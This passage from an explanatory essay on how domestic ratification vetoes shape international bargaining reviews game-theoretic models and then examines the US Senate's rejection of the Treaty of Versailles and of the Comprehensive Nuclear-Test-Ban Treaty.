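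Tarar's conclusions change when the negotiators do not know how constrained their counterparts are. A high constraint may still help, but the exact opposite of the Schelling conjecture can also happen. In one equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own), the negotiators take so long to agree that both end up worse off than if neither were constrained. Such delay is plausible because refusing an offer and accepting the losses from waiting is one of the few ways to show that a constraint is real.

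### Who gets the extra concessions

A tougher ratifier may win more for the country and still leave its leader worse off. *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining* (Tarar 2005) compares executives who answer to the whole nation with executives who answer to only part of it. A nationally elected president benefits from a domestic constraint, but an executive who answers to one group of voters loses when the constraint comes from legislators who answer to a different group. This can happen in a coalition government whose parties represent opposed groups.

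Suppose a prime minister represents farmers and depends on a coalition partner that represents steelworkers. The country is due to get 0.5 of the pie, and the partner requires 0.1 for steelworkers, which leaves 0.4 for farmers. If the partner raises its demand to 0.3, and the foreign side gives up another 0.1 to save the deal, the country's share rises to 0.6. But only 0.3 is left for the farmers, who are the people who might vote for the government again.

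Humphreys traces the result to another assumption, that legislators have something to fall back on if they refuse a deal. In Tarar's model, legislators without such a fallback have no effect on a parliamentary executive. The finding therefore applies to deals that legislators could comfortably do without.

Mo's earlier model, from 1994, also divides a country into groups with their own shares. According to Humphreys, domestic players can reject a division because they may later make proposals themselves. If they would demand a lot from the foreign country, that country has less to gain from delay, which helps the current negotiator. But a domestic player with a veto can also hurt the negotiator by becoming more demanding. Humphreys found that both effects disappear when the domestic players have no chance of becoming negotiators. On this reading, Mo's model is less about ratification than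 about a negotiator whom domestic rivals might replace.

Countries also differ in their internal rules for bargaining over who gains and who loses. In *Group Bargaining*, Yoo and Sethi (2024) study how these rules affect a country's power over its treaty partner. In their model, two countries share a finite resource, and each has winners and losers.

### Ratifiers who look ahead

In most of these models, ratifiers treat each deal as the last one they will see and approve it if they prefer it to no agreement. Humphreys argues that this is often unrealistic, because negotiators may resume talks after a trade or peace agreement is rejected. A ratifier who expects this may reject an acceptable deal to get a better one.

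In Humphreys's model, two negotiators take turns making offers. If one accepts the other's offer, it goes to a ratifier. If either the negotiator or the ratifier refuses, the other negotiator makes an offer in the next round. All three players lose from delay and prefer any deal to none. In most of the earlier models, a ratifier like this would have no effect because it would approve whatever the negotiators agreed.

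Humphreys finds that the ratifier still changes the outcome when it would rather wait a round for one negotiator's offer than accept the other's offer now. In most such cases, the negotiator whose offer the ratifier prefers does better than it would without a ratifier, no matter who proposes, and the other negotiator does worse. If ratifiers usually side with their own country's negotiator, this supports the Schelling conjecture.

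In one of Humphreys's examples, a home negotiator and a foreign negotiator divide a dollar, and each values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents today. Without a ratifier, the foreign negotiator would offer the home side 47 cents. With a home ratifier who receives a small part of whatever the home side gets and who values a dollar in the next round at 99 cents, Humphreys's formula gives an offer of 91 cents. The offer is higher because the foreign negotiator is in effect bargaining with the ratifier, who loses much less by waiting.

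If the ratifier receives no part of the home side's share, the offer goes back to 47 cents, because the ratifier has nothing to gain by holding out. This is why ratifiers have no effect in models where each player cares only about its own share. If the ratifier receives any part of the home side's share, however small, the offer jumps to 91 cents. A real legislature is unlikely to hold up a treaty for a negligible gain, so the example is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

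The effect of a veto also depends on which issues divide the negotiator from the ratifier. Humphreys finds that negotiators gain from a ratifier who is more extreme than they are on the issues that divide the two countries and agrees with them on everything else. Suppose two negotiators disagree over tariffs, but both want to leave labour standards out of the agreement. If the home legislature wants higher tariffs than its negotiator does, the foreign side has to give way on tariffs. If the legislature wants labour standards instead, the foreign side can win its approval by offering them, and the home negotiator gets nothing of value.

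A ratifier can even make both negotiators worse off when they largely agree and are in a hurry. In Humphreys's example, when one of them makes the offer, they would score 9 and 10 without a ratifier. A patient ratifier forces the proposer to include something neither negotiator wants, and the scores fall to 8.3 and 9.7.

Everyone in the model knows what everyone else wants, so the first offer always satisfies the ratifier and no deal fails. The model shows how the power to reject can improve the terms, but it can't explain why legislatures reject agreements. Iida's model, in which negotiators face uncertainty, comes closer to explaining rejection.

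### Voters as a later veto

Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, observe that formal ratification is rare and argue that leaders worry more about the next election. In their model, voters can replace the leader who made a deal, and the new leader may renegotiate it.

Suppose a foreign country offers to cooperate with the home country in return for policy concessions. The possible agreements are A (no concessions), B (moderate concessions) and C (large concessions). A dovish leader would prefer any of them to no deal. A hawkish leader would accept A or B but would prefer no deal to C. An election follows the first round of talks, and any deal made in that round becomes the starting point for the second.

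Suppose a hawk is in office and voters look ahead to what each candidate would achieve. If the hawk signs B now, either candidate would keep it after the election, so voters have no reason to prefer the hawk on this issue. If the hawk refuses, voters know that the foreign country would later get C from a dove but only B from a hawk. The hawk may therefore turn down a deal that would benefit both countries. Signing C can also help the hawk, because a re-elected hawk could credibly threaten to leave the agreement and win better terms, while a dove could not. Melnick and Smith find that in extreme cases hawks accept worse deals than doves do.

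These results depend on voters looking ahead. Voters who look back reward or punish a leader according to whether the deal improved on the previous situation. Melnick and Smith conclude that the Schelling conjecture holds only under some assumptions about how voters judge their leaders. In *Re-election and Renegotiation*, another model in which an election may bring in a new negotiator, that prospect sometimes helps the talks succeed and sometimes makes them fail.

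### Adding more veto players

Tsebelis's definition of a veto player, in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, implies that adding one never enlarges the set of possible changes, because each new veto player adds a condition that a change must meet.

Suppose a country pays 30 million dollars a year into an international fund, and each veto player wants the payment to be as close as possible to their own ideal figure. A president whose ideal is 60 million prefers anything between 30 and 90 million to the status quo. A finance minister whose ideal is 45 million prefers anything between 30 and 60 million, so the two can agree on any figure in that range. The table shows what happens if a third veto player joins.

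| Ideal figure of the new veto player | What the new player prefers to 30 million | What all three can agree on |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 30 to 70 | 30 to 60 |
| 35 million | 30 to 40 | 30 to 40 |
| 20 million | 10 to 30 | Nothing |

A new veto player with an ideal of 50 makes no difference, because it would approve every change that the president and the minister could agree on. Tsebelis calls this absorption. Counting veto players can therefore be misleading, because five bodies controlled by the same party may allow more change than two controlled by rivals.

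Tsebelis's absorption rule assumes that veto players only compare a deal with the status quo. The rule would count Humphreys's ratifier as absorbed, because that ratifier prefers every deal to the status quo. Yet the ratifier can change the terms by refusing and waiting. An absorbed veto player may therefore affect which agreement the negotiators choose, even if it leaves the set of possible agreements unchanged.

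### The arithmetic of many approvals

People often estimate a deal's chances by multiplying the probabilities that each body will approve it. If ten bodies must approve a deal and each independently has a 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all ten approve is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. For a 90 percent chance overall, each body would need to be about 99 percent likely to approve.

Independence is a poor assumption, because legislators and regulators follow the same news, belong to the same parties and watch the same polls. If ten bodies each approve 90 percent of the time and always decide alike, the chance that all of them approve is also 90 percent. If a scandal makes all ten refuse in 8 cases out of 100, and otherwise each refuses independently about 2.2 percent of the time, each body still approves 90 percent of the time, but the chance that all ten approve is about 74 percent.

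Bodies with a veto can also refuse different deals, which tends to happen when one dislikes exactly the terms that another insists on. If ten bodies each refused a different tenth of all deals, no deal would pass.

The multiplication also assumes that the deal's terms are fixed, but negotiators can change them. In the earlier pie example, with one ratifier and no extra cost of failure, the best offer was 0.6 and a third of deals failed. If the foreign side needs the approval of two ratifiers with independent minimums, its best offer rises to about 0.73 and only 21 percent of deals fail. With three ratifiers, the best offer is 0.8 and none fail. The additional vetoes improve the home country's terms and make failure less likely because the foreign side offers more instead of counting on a low minimum.

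This works only because the foreign side can offer 0.8. If its own ratifiers insist on keeping 0.3, it cannot offer more than 0.7. With ten independent ratifiers at home, an offer of 0.7 passes only about 16 percent of the time. Requiring many approvals is therefore much riskier when there is little room between the two countries' limits.

### Better terms or deadlock

A veto is most likely to bring better terms when the other side has a lot to lose from failure and is able to concede what the ratifier wants. A veto also helps more if the other side can see that the constraint is real. The negotiator benefits personally only if the extra concessions go to people or aims that the negotiator cares about. For example, a president who is indifferent to steel gains little when the Senate extracts concessions on steel.

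A single veto player who prefers the status quo to anything the other side can offer is enough to cause deadlock, however well informed everyone is. Where an acceptable deal exists, uncertainty is the main threat to it, especially if the negotiator is also uncertain and gets only one attempt. A second attempt can succeed if the first failed because the offer was too low, but ratifiers who expect a second attempt have a reason to reject the first offer. Laboratory experiments can separate these effects because the experimenter sets each player's minimum acceptable deal.

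In the models, the ratifier decides promptly and on the merits of the deal. But a ratifier can also block a deal by not voting on it, as the US Senate has done with the Law of the Sea Convention, and then nobody has to defend a rejection in public. A legislator may also reject an agreement to damage the leader who signed it. In that case, negotiating better terms abroad would not win the legislator's vote and could even make rejection more likely.

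Most of the models also end when the ratifiers approve the deal. The election models continue past that point, since a later leader may renegotiate or leave, but they don't include a legislature that approves a deal and then refuses to fund it. A veto that wins generous promises is worth less if the other side doubts that the country will keep its own promises, and a negotiator who emphasizes how hard the legislature is to control may encourage that doubt.

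## The League of Nations in the US Senate, 1919–1920

On 19 March 1920 the US Senate voted 49 to 35 for the Treaty of Versailles, seven votes short of the two-thirds needed to approve it. The treaty made peace with Germany after the First World War. Its first 26 articles created the League of Nations, an organization for preventing future wars, which President Woodrow Wilson had gone to Europe to negotiate. Most senators would have accepted US membership in the League on some terms, but no set of terms won a two-thirds majority.

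### Wilson's delegation and the Republican Senate

Wilson, a Democrat, left for Paris in December 1918, a month after the Republicans won control of Congress. They held 49 of the 96 seats in the new Senate. Their leader, Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts, also chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and he and Wilson detested each other.

Wilson took no senator with him. Teaching American History's *Wilson's Failure?* counts this among the missteps that doomed the treaty, and argues that Wilson should have included Lodge. (It also claims that the delegation had no Republicans, which is wrong. Henry White, a retired diplomat, was one, but he had no vote in the Senate.)

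When Wilson came home for three weeks in February 1919, Lodge got 39 senators to sign a statement raising doubts about the negotiations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles*. In a full Senate, 33 votes were enough to block a treaty, so both Wilson and the Allies had good reason to think that the draft lay outside the American win-set. Wilson obtained some changes in Paris. But when asked in July what he would do if senators revised the finished treaty, he replied, "I shall consent to nothing. The Senate must take its medicine."

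### Article 10 and the Lodge reservations

The main dispute was over Article 10, in which League members promised to "respect and preserve as against external aggression" one another's territory and independence. If an attack came, the League's Council would "advise upon the means" of keeping this promise (Arizona State University, *Covenant of League of Nations and Lodge Reservations*, 2021). Lodge had once supported the idea of a league to keep the peace, but he objected that Article 10 could draw Americans into wars the United States had not chosen.

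His answer was a list of fourteen reservations, which Lodge (1919), in *The Senate and the League of Nations*, set out in full. Under the second, the United States would have no obligation to defend another country, or to use its forces under any article of the treaty, unless Congress decided to do so in that particular case. Other reservations would have:

- let Congress take the country out of the League without the president's signature;
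- kept immigration, tariffs and other domestic matters away from the League;
- put the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of keeping European powers out of the Americas, outside its jurisdiction;
- freed the United States from any League decision in which an empire and its dominions had cast more than one vote, which was aimed at Britain;
- withheld American assent to the articles giving Japan Germany's former rights in the Chinese province of Shantung.

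The reservation on Article 10 changed less in law than either side claimed, because only Congress could declare war with or without it. But without the reservation, a refusal by Congress might have broken an American promise. The reservation removed that promise, which Wilson thought was the heart of the treaty. William Borah of Idaho, who opposed the League in any form, thought the reservation was too weak. He argued that an American would sit on the Council and help make its decisions, leaving Congress with a "bare technical right to refuse" that it would not dare to use.

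### Amending a deal already struck

The Senate wrote its conditions after Wilson had made his concessions. He had supported German reparations in return for the other powers' support for the League, according to Teaching American History. Borah told the Senate that Japan had refused to sign without Shantung. Striking out the Shantung articles would therefore have withdrawn the concession Japan had required for its signature. Joseph Robinson, a Democrat loyal to Wilson, predicted that Japan would never accept this. Canada, Australia and New Zealand protested against the reservation on dominion votes, according to a December 1919 press cable held by the National Library of New Zealand.

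The other governments also had to agree to the changes in some form. *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 70*, in Voteview's archive of roll calls, records that on 7 November 1919 the Senate voted 48 to 40 to require acceptance by at least three of the four main Allies (Britain, France, Italy and Japan). Robinson said the requirement's only purpose was to make ratification difficult. According to notes by Wilson's doctor (Grayson, 1919, *Hitchcock Interview with the President on the Peace Treaty*), Wilson complained to Senator Gilbert Hitchcock, who led the treaty's supporters, that it was humiliating to have to ask Germany to accept reservations. But the Senate's condition did not require Germany's consent.

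In March 1920 Lodge replaced the condition with an easier one. Any Allied government that did not object before the United States deposited its ratification would count as having accepted the reservations. In the Senate debate (Congressional Record, 1920), George Norris, a Republican, pointed out that some governments might have to consult their own legislatures, and that the president could deposit the ratification before they had time to answer. Lodge replied that governments normally accepted reservations without going back to parliament. Denmark had put the sale of the Virgin Islands to a popular vote and to both houses of its parliament, but its executive alone accepted the American reservation to that treaty.

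Whether the Allies would have accepted Lodge's terms is uncertain, and British signals changed over the winter. In November the British ambassador, Lord Grey, and his French colleague told Hitchcock that they expected their countries to reject a treaty amended in this way. By early February Grey had published a letter arguing that the Allies would do well to accept American cooperation on American terms. This was only his personal opinion, as The Spectator's *An American Transformation* noted. But according to a wire report in the National Library of New Zealand's *U.S. and Peace*, several senators said Grey had shown them a cable in which the prime minister, David Lloyd George, called Lodge's reservations "satisfactory". The cable is second-hand evidence, and it does not show whether Japan would have accepted them. In March Lodge's side softened the Shantung reservation by removing the names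 of China and Japan, but the reservation still withheld assent to the same articles.

### The blocs and Wilson's speaking tour

About fifteen senators, nearly all Republicans, opposed the League on any terms and became known as the "irreconcilables". The other 34 or so Republicans were "reservationists", who would join if the Senate attached conditions. Historians usually class ten or twelve of them as mild reservationists, who wanted modest conditions and were keen to pass the treaty. The remaining twenty-odd were strong reservationists, who sided with Lodge on Article 10. Most of the 47 Democrats followed Wilson.

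In September 1919 Wilson tried to change these numbers by appealing to the public. Putnam observed that people who would each gain a little from a deal often stay out of the fight, and Wilson was trying to bring them in. He had reason to hope, because public opinion overwhelmingly favoured ratification when he returned from Paris and 32 state legislatures had passed resolutions supporting the treaty, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. In three weeks he travelled more than 8,000 miles and gave forty speeches. After speaking in Pueblo, Colorado, on 25 September, he fell ill and returned to Washington, where he had a major stroke a week later.

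The tour did not produce the votes. In November only one Republican, Porter McCumber of North Dakota, supported the treaty as Wilson had signed it. One likely reason is that voters who liked the idea of a League could also be content with Lodge's version, so their enthusiasm gave Republicans little reason to drop their conditions. Senators also serve six-year terms, so although Wilson promised from his sickbed to campaign against his opponents "whenever they come up for re-election", for many of them that was years away.

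### The votes

On 18 November 1919 Wilson wrote to Hitchcock that Lodge's resolution would mean the "nullification" of the treaty, and that he hoped the treaty's friends would vote against the resolution. The Senate voted the next day.

| Date | Version of the treaty | For | Against | Votes short of two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1919 | With Lodge's reservations | 39 | 55 | 24 |
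| 19 November 1919 | The same, reconsidered | 41 | 51 | 21 |
| 19 November 1919 | Without reservations | 38 | 53 | 23 |
| 19 March 1920 | With revised reservations | 49 | 35 | 7 |

Later accounts disagree about when the Senate voted in November on the treaty without reservations. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center puts the vote a day after the one on Lodge's version, and President Profiles' *The treaty fight in the United States 1919 1920* puts it before that vote. But Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 139* dates it to 19 November, and a newspaper report from the time, Utah Digital Newspapers' *Reject Peace Pact at Closing Session*, gives the order shown in the table.

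Lodge's version lost in November because loyal Democrats and irreconcilables voted against it. The version without reservations lost because reservationists and irreconcilables voted against it. In Putnam's example of a divided public, two rival deals can both pass because a small group prefers either of them to nothing. In the Senate, reservationists and Democrats together had around 80 votes. If each group had been willing to vote for the other's version rather than have no treaty, either version would have passed easily.

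Many of them thought they would get another chance. Wilson wrote in his letter that defeating Lodge's resolution would probably open the door to a "genuine resolution of ratification". Hitchcock planned to offer milder reservations next and then seek a compromise, according to the Marlborough Express' *The Peace Treaty* (1919). Even Borah told the Senate that the treaty would pass sooner or later with roughly the reservations it already had. Humphreys's model predicts this behaviour from ratifiers who expect a later offer, except that here no acceptable offer followed. The two parties looked for a compromise that winter, but neither Lodge nor Wilson would give way on Article 10.

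In March, 21 Democrats defied Wilson and joined 28 Republicans in voting for the treaty with reservations. Twelve Republicans and 23 Democrats voted against it. Blocking the treaty required 29 votes, so the irreconcilable Republicans could not have done it alone. If seven of the 23 Democrats had switched sides, the vote would have been 56 to 28, exactly the two-thirds required.

Absences did not affect the outcome. Eight supporters had agreed not to vote in exchange for four opponents doing the same, a ratio that matched the two-thirds requirement. If all 96 senators had voted, the treaty would have received 57 votes, still seven short of the 64 it needed.

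Wilson's instruction was therefore decisive. Irvine Lenroot, a Republican, said after the March vote that the treaty could not pass with these reservations until the president allowed Democrats to vote for it. Even with seven more Democratic votes, the United States might not have joined the League, because Wilson could have refused to ratify the treaty. Hitchcock called it "improbable" that Wilson would accept the amended treaty. In November, Hitchcock had said that Wilson would rather see the Senate defeat the treaty than take responsibility for rejecting it himself.

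### Was a deal available?

Many accounts blame Wilson's obstinacy, and some blame his stroke. On this view, a deal was available and a healthier or more flexible president would have taken it. Wilson's illness may have hardened his position, but it did not create it, because he had already said in July, before the major stroke, that he would consent to nothing. The illness certainly cut him off from people who might have changed his mind. President Profiles describes a sick man, isolated in the White House, who could no longer grasp political realities. Grayson's notes partly support this. On 17 November, Wilson complained that his wife and doctor had kept a good deal from him, and he asked Hitchcock to explain what had happened in the Senate over the past month. He did not oppose every reservation, and told Hitchcock that he would accept interpretations that left the substance of the treaty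 alone.

If partisanship was the main cause, Wilson could have conceded a great deal and still lost. Teaching American History argues that Lodge knew Wilson would never accept the reservations and had no intention of seeing the treaty approved. On that view, Lodge would have answered any concession with a new demand. The March vote is some evidence against this, because Lodge and 27 other Republicans voted for the treaty after he had made it easier for the Allies to accept. But a senator who expected the president to kill the treaty risked little by voting for it. During the debate, William King of Utah asked why the wording mattered if the president was going to kill the treaty anyway. Lodge's motives are hard to settle, but the mild reservationists wanted the treaty, and a compromise would have needed their votes more than his.

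The disagreement over war powers was also real. If Wilson needed a binding promise to defend other members and the reservationists would accept none, no wording could have satisfied both, and the treaty was bound to fail however well the two men got on. Article 10 was the one point on which neither would move. Yet on 15 March the Senate adopted the revised reservation on Article 10 by 56 to 26 (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 237*). The 56 votes were more than two-thirds of the total, though some probably came from irreconcilables who were glad to weaken a treaty they meant to vote against. Four days later 21 Democrats accepted the treaty with that reservation in it, so for them, at least, having the United States in the League mattered more than the difference over Article 10.

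The Senate's votes therefore suggest that Wilson could have won its approval by March 1920, on Lodge's terms or something close to them, and that he personally rejected this deal. The Allies would also have had to accept those terms, but Wilson never formally asked them.

### Consequences abroad

The treaty took effect on 10 January 1920, between the two Senate votes, and the League began work without the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations judges that the League was less effective as a result, though it concedes that flaws in the organization and the harsh peace might have doomed it anyway. In 1921 the United States made a separate peace with Germany that left out the League. The Senate attached a condition to that treaty as well that barred the country from taking part in any body set up under it without an act of Congress, according to the Office of the Historian's *Miscellaneous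 provisions (Art. 434 to 440)*.

France suffered a more direct loss. It had given up its demand to separate the Rhineland from Germany in return for a promise from Wilson and Lloyd George to come to its aid if Germany attacked without provocation. Wilson signed the American guarantee on the same day as the main treaty and sent it to the Senate on 29 July 1919. The Senate never considered it and returned it to the State Department in 1935, according to the Office of the Historian's *Status of the Treaties of the Conference*. Britain had made its own guarantee depend on the American one, so France lost both.

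## The nuclear test ban treaty and the Senate vote of 1999

On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present". It was the first security treaty the Senate had defeated since Versailles. A day earlier, 62 of the 100 senators had asked their leaders to postpone the vote, but the rules let a handful of senators block the delay.

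### Forty-four vetoes

Parties to the treaty promise in Article I not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (NPT Briefing Book, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). The five nuclear powers that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty all take this to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Smaller "subcritical" experiments remain legal. The treaty also provides for a worldwide monitoring network and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites.

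The treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. These are the states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The negotiators presumably wrote such a strict rule because a ban that left out some of the countries most able to build a bomb would have been of little use to the others. The rule gives each of the 44 a veto, unlike the High Seas Treaty, which any sixty states could bring into force.

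Nine of the states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force have not done so, according to *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026). China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have only signed it, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The treaty had 179 ratifications by September 2026 but was still not in force, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that some governments have tied their own ratification to that of the United States, so one country's refusal can give others a reason to refuse.

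### Two years without a hearing

President Clinton was the first leader to sign the treaty, on 24 September 1996, and he sent it to the Senate a year later. It went to the Foreign Relations Committee, whose chairman, Jesse Helms, opposed it. In January 1998 Helms wrote to Clinton that he would hold no hearings on it until the administration had submitted two unrelated agreements, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and amendments to a 1972 treaty on missile defence.

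Helms needed nobody's vote to keep the treaty in committee. The power to decide what a legislature votes on, when and in what form is called agenda control. A chairman who uses it to hold back a treaty has a veto in practice, though the Constitution gives him none. The delay also kept senators uninformed. Both sides put off preparing for a debate they didn't expect, according to the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, an account by a leading campaigner for the treaty. Richard Lugar, a Republican who specialized in foreign affairs, later told the Senate that many of its members knew little about the treaty.

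In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators wrote to Helms to ask for hearings on the treaty. He suggested in reply that they help him by asking the president for the two agreements. In September Byron Dorgan, a Democrat from North Dakota, threatened to hold up the Senate's other business until it debated the treaty.

### Lott's timetable

The Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, had meanwhile been counting votes. Jon Kyl of Arizona, who was lobbying fellow Republicans against the treaty, said that 34 senators had agreed by 14 September to vote no, exactly enough to defeat it. Supporters believed they needed about 15 of the 20 to 25 undecided senators, according to *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (Kimball, 1999). This implies about 52 votes in favour and no more than 28 against, so the two counts could not both be right.

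On 29 September, as Democrats prepared a resolution calling for a vote by the following March, Lott offered them a vote within eight days. They bargained for slightly more time and accepted on 1 October. The Senate would vote as soon as 12 October, after 14 or 18 hours of debate (accounts differ), and each party's leaders could propose one amendment. The arrangement needed unanimous consent, so any Democrat could have blocked it. The Democrats accepted because they expected the treaty to wait until at least the middle of 2001 otherwise. Joseph Biden said it was better to go "with the world knowing who killed you" if the treaty was going to die.

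Within days it was clear that the treaty would lose, and both parties' leaders looked for a way to postpone the vote. Lott wanted Clinton to request the delay and to promise not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton requested the delay in writing but would not make the promise. According to Kimball, the White House thought events abroad might require ratification sooner, and the promise might also have weakened the legal case for continuing to observe the treaty as a signatory.

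On 12 October the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, offered a pledge not to seek a vote before 2001 unless circumstances changed, and Lott tentatively agreed. But undoing the timetable also required unanimous consent, and Helms, Kyl and a few others told Lott they would object. One of them, Bob Smith of New Hampshire, said on the floor that postponement would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty, and that there was "no conservative victory in that".

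As a last resort, the Democrats moved to set the treaty aside, which needed only a simple majority. Lott did not release Republicans to support it, and it failed on a party-line vote.

| Decision | Support required | Support it had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule the vote | All 100 senators | No objection | Agreed |
| Postpone it by agreement | All 100 senators | 62 signed a letter in favour | A few senators blocked it |
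| Set the treaty aside by motion | A simple majority | 45 | Failed |
| Approve the treaty | 67 | 48 | Failed |

The Senate formally rejected the treaty, although a count of senators' opinions would have predicted a postponement. Even many of the treaty's opponents preferred to postpone the vote, including Pete Domenici of New Mexico, who warned of "international ramifications for killing it". The hardliners got a rejection because Lott had set the date under a rule that let any one of them block a change.

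The timetable also ruled out bargaining over conditions. In 1919 and 1920 the Senate spent months drafting reservations that might attract a two-thirds majority, but in 1999 each party could offer only one amendment, which left supporters almost no room to do the same. The debate included six "safeguards" that Clinton had announced in 1995, such as money for the weapons laboratories, but nobody had time to negotiate new ones with doubtful senators. A month after the defeat, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the administration was open to additional conditions.

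### Small tests and old warheads

Opponents argued mainly that other countries could cheat without detection and that the United States could not keep its own warheads reliable without testing them.

Paul Robinson, director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, testified that explosions below a kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) could be useful for certain designs, and that monitors were very unlikely ever to identify them as nuclear tests. A country that cheated this way would gain on the United States, which would obey the ban. Defense Secretary William Cohen and the top US military officer replied that tests small enough to escape detection were not militarily significant. The same small tests would be just as hard to detect without the treaty, and supporters pointed out that it would give the United States more monitoring stations and a right to request inspections.

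The opponents' best-known witness on reliability was James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, he testified that confidence in the arsenal would inevitably decline, and that the programme meant to replace testing would not be fully working for another ten years. He particularly disliked that the ban was permanent. Lott and Kyl cited a 1987 laboratory report that found a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems.

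Supporters had a more recent study, from 1996, in which the three weapons laboratories reviewed about 830 defects found in stockpiled weapons between 1958 and 1993. Nuclear tests had uncovered less than 1 percent of them. Both figures could be roughly right, because a few serious defects might affect a large share of the designs and still be a tiny share of all defects.

The laboratory directors did not help the treaty much. They told senators they were heading into "uncharted waters", and opponents quoted them. The next day they wrote that they were confident they could maintain the arsenal without testing if Congress fully funded their programme, which cost 4.5 billion dollars a year. In Putnam's terms, the money was a side payment that kept the laboratories aligned with the administration. But the money also gave them a reason to stress how hard the work was, since their budgets depended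 on it.

Under another of the safeguards, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test if a warhead essential to deterrence could no longer be certified as safe and reliable. This was a fairly good answer to Schlesinger's worry about permanence, at least for anyone who trusted a future president to use it.

### Party or substance

Lott told reporters that senators had rejected the treaty on its merits and that politics had played no part. Kimball thought the rejection might have had more to do with senators' views of Clinton and the Monica Lewinsky scandal than with nuclear testing. Forty-four Democrats and four Republicans voted for the treaty, and fifty Republicans and one independent voted against it. This nearly party-line vote fits either explanation, because Republicans could have shared a sincere distrust of arms control.

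The vote on setting the treaty aside is better evidence of party discipline. At least 17 of the 62 senators who had asked in writing for a delay were not Democrats. The motion concerned only timing, and it would have passed if six of these non-Democrats had supported it, but none did.

It is harder to show that partisanship kept the treaty from winning a two-thirds majority. Even if all 62 had voted for it, it would have fallen five votes short. Lugar complained that the process was rushed and politicized, but he also gave reasons for opposing the treaty itself. A longer debate with room for conditions might have won over some of the senators Kyl had counted in September. But most of them had committed themselves before the hearings began, and a senator who has promised party leaders a vote is hard to sway.

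Public opinion had little effect. Kimball cites a poll from June 1999 in which 82 percent of Americans, and 80 percent of Republicans, wanted the Senate to approve the treaty. In another poll, taken after the defeat, only 47 percent said the Senate's rejection was a bad thing. Much of the support was evidently mild, and a senator could ignore it at little risk.

### After the vote

Clinton announced within hours that the United States would continue the testing moratorium it had observed since 1992. Albright wrote to foreign governments that the United States would still honour its obligations as a signatory. Lott and Helms replied that the Senate's vote had ended those obligations. The Arms Control Association argued that established practice let the president decide whether they continued, and cited Jimmy Carter, who went on observing an arms treaty the Senate had never approved.

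Later presidents kept the moratorium, but none got the treaty ratified. *Bolton Says U.S. Will Not Resume Nuclear Testing* (International Information Programs, 2002) reported that George W. Bush's administration had no plans to test and would not seek Senate action on the treaty. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but used his influence with the Senate on a different arms treaty.

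Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, after the Senate had rejected it, which suggests that the American vote did not determine what other countries did. In 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification, citing the American failure to ratify. That reason looks at least partly like a pretext, because Russia was then in the second year of its full-scale war in Ukraine. Russia remains a signatory, and its officials said it was ready to test if the United States did.

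In October 2025 President Trump announced he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department maintains the warheads, quickly denied any plans to resume nuclear testing. At the United Nations that autumn, the United States cast the only vote against a resolution supporting the treaty, explaining that it was not currently pursuing ratification.

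The State Department's Thomas DiNanno then gave a reason for the order in a speech circulated as a *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. He accused Russia and China of secret tests, including a Chinese one on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled its tests by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. China called the accusation groundless.

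The treaty's organization could not settle the matter. Its network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, but both were far below about 500 tons of TNT, the smallest nuclear explosion it can identify, according to the CTBTO (2026). Other checks, including inspections, will be available only once the treaty enters into force.

By late September 2026 the United States had still not carried out a nuclear test. The NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of the warheads, announced that on 30 September the country set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect decoupled tests. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was pressing China for mutual visits to nuclear sites.

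### Restraint without ratification

Countries set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty. Since it opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested. Of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, these are the three that never signed. Only North Korea has tested this century, most recently in 2017.

The treaty does not fully explain the halt in testing. The American moratorium began four years before it, and a country with a large arsenal and long experience of testing may have little to learn from another explosion. When Trump ordered tests in 2025, he cited what other countries were doing, not doubts about old American warheads. But China's last acknowledged test was in 1996, the year the treaty opened for signature. China had conducted only 45 tests, far fewer than the United States, so it is harder to explain its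 decision to stop by saying it had little left to learn.

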